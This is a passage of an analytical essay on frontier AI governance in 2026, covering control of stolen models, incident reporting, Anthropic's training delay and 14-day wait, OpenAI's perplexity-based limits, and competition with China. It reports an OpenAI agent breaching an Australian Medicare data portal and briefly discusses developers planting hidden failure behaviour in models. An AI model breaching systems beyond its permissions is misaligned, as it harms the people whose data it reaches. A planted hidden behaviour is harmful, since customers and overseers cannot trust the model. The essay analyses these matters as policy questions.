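How much control a captor needs depends on how it wants to use the model. A team of hackers looking for flaws in foreign networks can check each result, run the model on isolated machines and tolerate some bad behaviour. A government using the model to run its air defences would need to trust it in untested situations. Even the Pentagon, with a contract and Anthropic's cooperation, doesn't have that kind of assurance about Claude, and Anthropic thinks Claude is not ready for autonomous weapons. A captor could probably get plenty of useful work out of a stolen model under supervision, but it could not safely let the model act alone.

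A developer might deliberately plant a hidden behaviour, such as making the model fail on machines the developer does not recognise. That could make a stolen copy useless. But it would also give legitimate customers a reason to distrust the product, since the Pentagon's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might do something like this to the Pentagon. A government that wanted its suppliers to build in such behaviour as a defence against China would have to accept it in its own systems, or buy a separate version and trust the supplier to have left it out.

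### What governments find out late

According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*, Amodei's worst case is a powerful model that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives straight to its army or surveillance agencies. The state would then own, command and conceal its AI, and outsiders might well not know if such a project existed in 2026. In the cases that became public, a company usually had the information and a government lacked it.

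In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The victim loses the same amount of time whether a developer is slow to notice an incident or slow to report it.

Companies also keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that figures OpenAI published in November include an internal model more advanced than its latest release, GPT-6.2. Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra after the successor did worse in safety tests. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused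 general releases of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Withholding a model from release protects the public from its faults and keeps rivals from distilling it, but it also means that very few people outside the company know what the model can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) accepts that, beyond reports of particular risks and incidents, the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories.

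In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei's reason was that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). METR's researchers have since examined internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase was due to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

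Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators get less access than employees because the companies want to keep their intellectual property secret. Limiting access is convenient for the companies, but it also has a legitimate purpose, since every outsider who can read their training methods is one more person who might leak them.

In September the White House also announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Players in RAND's exercises had wanted a channel like this. Its usefulness will depend on how quickly companies must report incidents to the government. If the American government learned of a serious incident as late as the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach, it would not alert China until three months after the event. By then Chinese investigators might have traced an attack to American computers and concluded that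 the American government was behind it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the protection of its weights and the alignment of the model. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development but argues that companies must slow down enough to get through the current period safely.

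The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. These measures were overdue, since the company's security assessors had put it at or slightly below SL3.

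Anthropic's decision was much easier than the committee's choice about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, because the model it postponed did not exist yet. No customer lost anything, and there was no model that could be stolen or could resist being shut down. Early delays are easier for these reasons, but they also come before anyone can test whether the model is dangerous.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for work on safety, security and alignment. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

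The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped, because researchers can carry on with the old one. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old model does, a wait of w days sets the company back by

d = w(1 − 1/s)

days. With a model that doubles the speed, a 14-day wait costs seven days and a wait of 60 to 90 days costs 30 to 45. With a model that speeds up research by only a fifth, the 14-day wait costs little more than two days. With one that multiplies the speed by ten, it costs nearly 13. The rule has little effect while AI helps only a little and comes close to a full stop when AI does most of the work, which is when Amodei thinks it matters most.

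### Pachocki's shared limits

Eight days earlier, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a limit for the whole industry. Developers would agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a specified milestone, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. They would then set the next limit. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki had already written about the sobering prospect of machines much smarter than people and, Exame reports, called for voluntary slowdowns until the laboratories had common safety standards.

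Pachocki wants to measure that level partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a test contains N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's results, in which a lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these scores correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 and 2.5 equally likely tokens, respectively. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appear below 0.8. After an upgrade to a model scoring about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began to arrive one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does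 not know what they will be.

Pachocki argues for a limit because deep learning research might follow the same course as mathematics. As soon as 2027, AI could produce a rush of advances in training methods, faster than anyone could improve the monitoring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal. Publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, but Pachocki judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

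Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for a rule. It covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were nearly three years apart and almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its internal code, which outsiders do not have. Publishing the sample would let others repeat the test, but the code might then end up in training data and make later scores look better than they should.

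Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, which would meet some of these objections. He did not propose a first limit or a date.

### Whether rivals would gain

Amodei argues for slowing down because a delay would be more useful now than in 2023. Thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause that year, but models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from one. Today's models provide plenty of real failures to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

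The case against slowing down is that competitors may not do the same. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months in general. A six-week delay equals 12% to 23% of that lead, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. Amodei objects to a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but by these figures Anthropic could wait several more weeks without losing the lead over China. Competition at home better explains why Anthropic has not slowed down more on its own, and why Amodei wants a law that binds everyone.

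Mowshowitz thinks America has more room for caution towards China than Amodei allows. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every country, since worries about China would not be an objection to one. Distillation is another reason to doubt that Chinese companies would gain the full six weeks. A company that learns from Claude's answers also has to wait for the next Claude, whereas one that relies on its own research can use the whole delay to catch up.

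Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay to pretraining, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready. The company had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. It also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The critic concedes that the delay is probably real, since a false statement in the filing would have carried legal risk. But in Patell and Guest's model, a signal works only if others can see it. A foreign government that cannot see the delay has no reason to feel safer, so Anthropic gives up part of its lead without reassuring anyone abroad. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates, although the Chinese government might not believe an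 American organisation.

All the measures that anyone took or proposed in these months left most AI work going on, and somebody could reverse each of them.

| Measure | What continues | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay in training | All its existing models, and their sale | Anthropic's own judgement, from January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research with older models, and safety work with the new one | Two weeks, for each new model |
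| Anthropic's restricted clusters | Research that has not yet moved into them | No set date |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Use of the models inside the company | Better detection of misuse |
| OpenAI's cancelled release | OpenAI's other models | A later decision to release it |
| Pachocki's shared limits | Everything, until developers agree on a limit | A milestone in monitoring |
| The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | Claude for other customers | A court ruling or a new agreement |

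Voluntary promises are the easiest to reverse. Mowshowitz reports that a revised version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were low enough. Amodei now says voluntary commitments are not enough and wants regulators to be able to block a model's release, internal use or training. Such a regulator could stop a company that wanted to continue, but would have no authority over a copy in another country.
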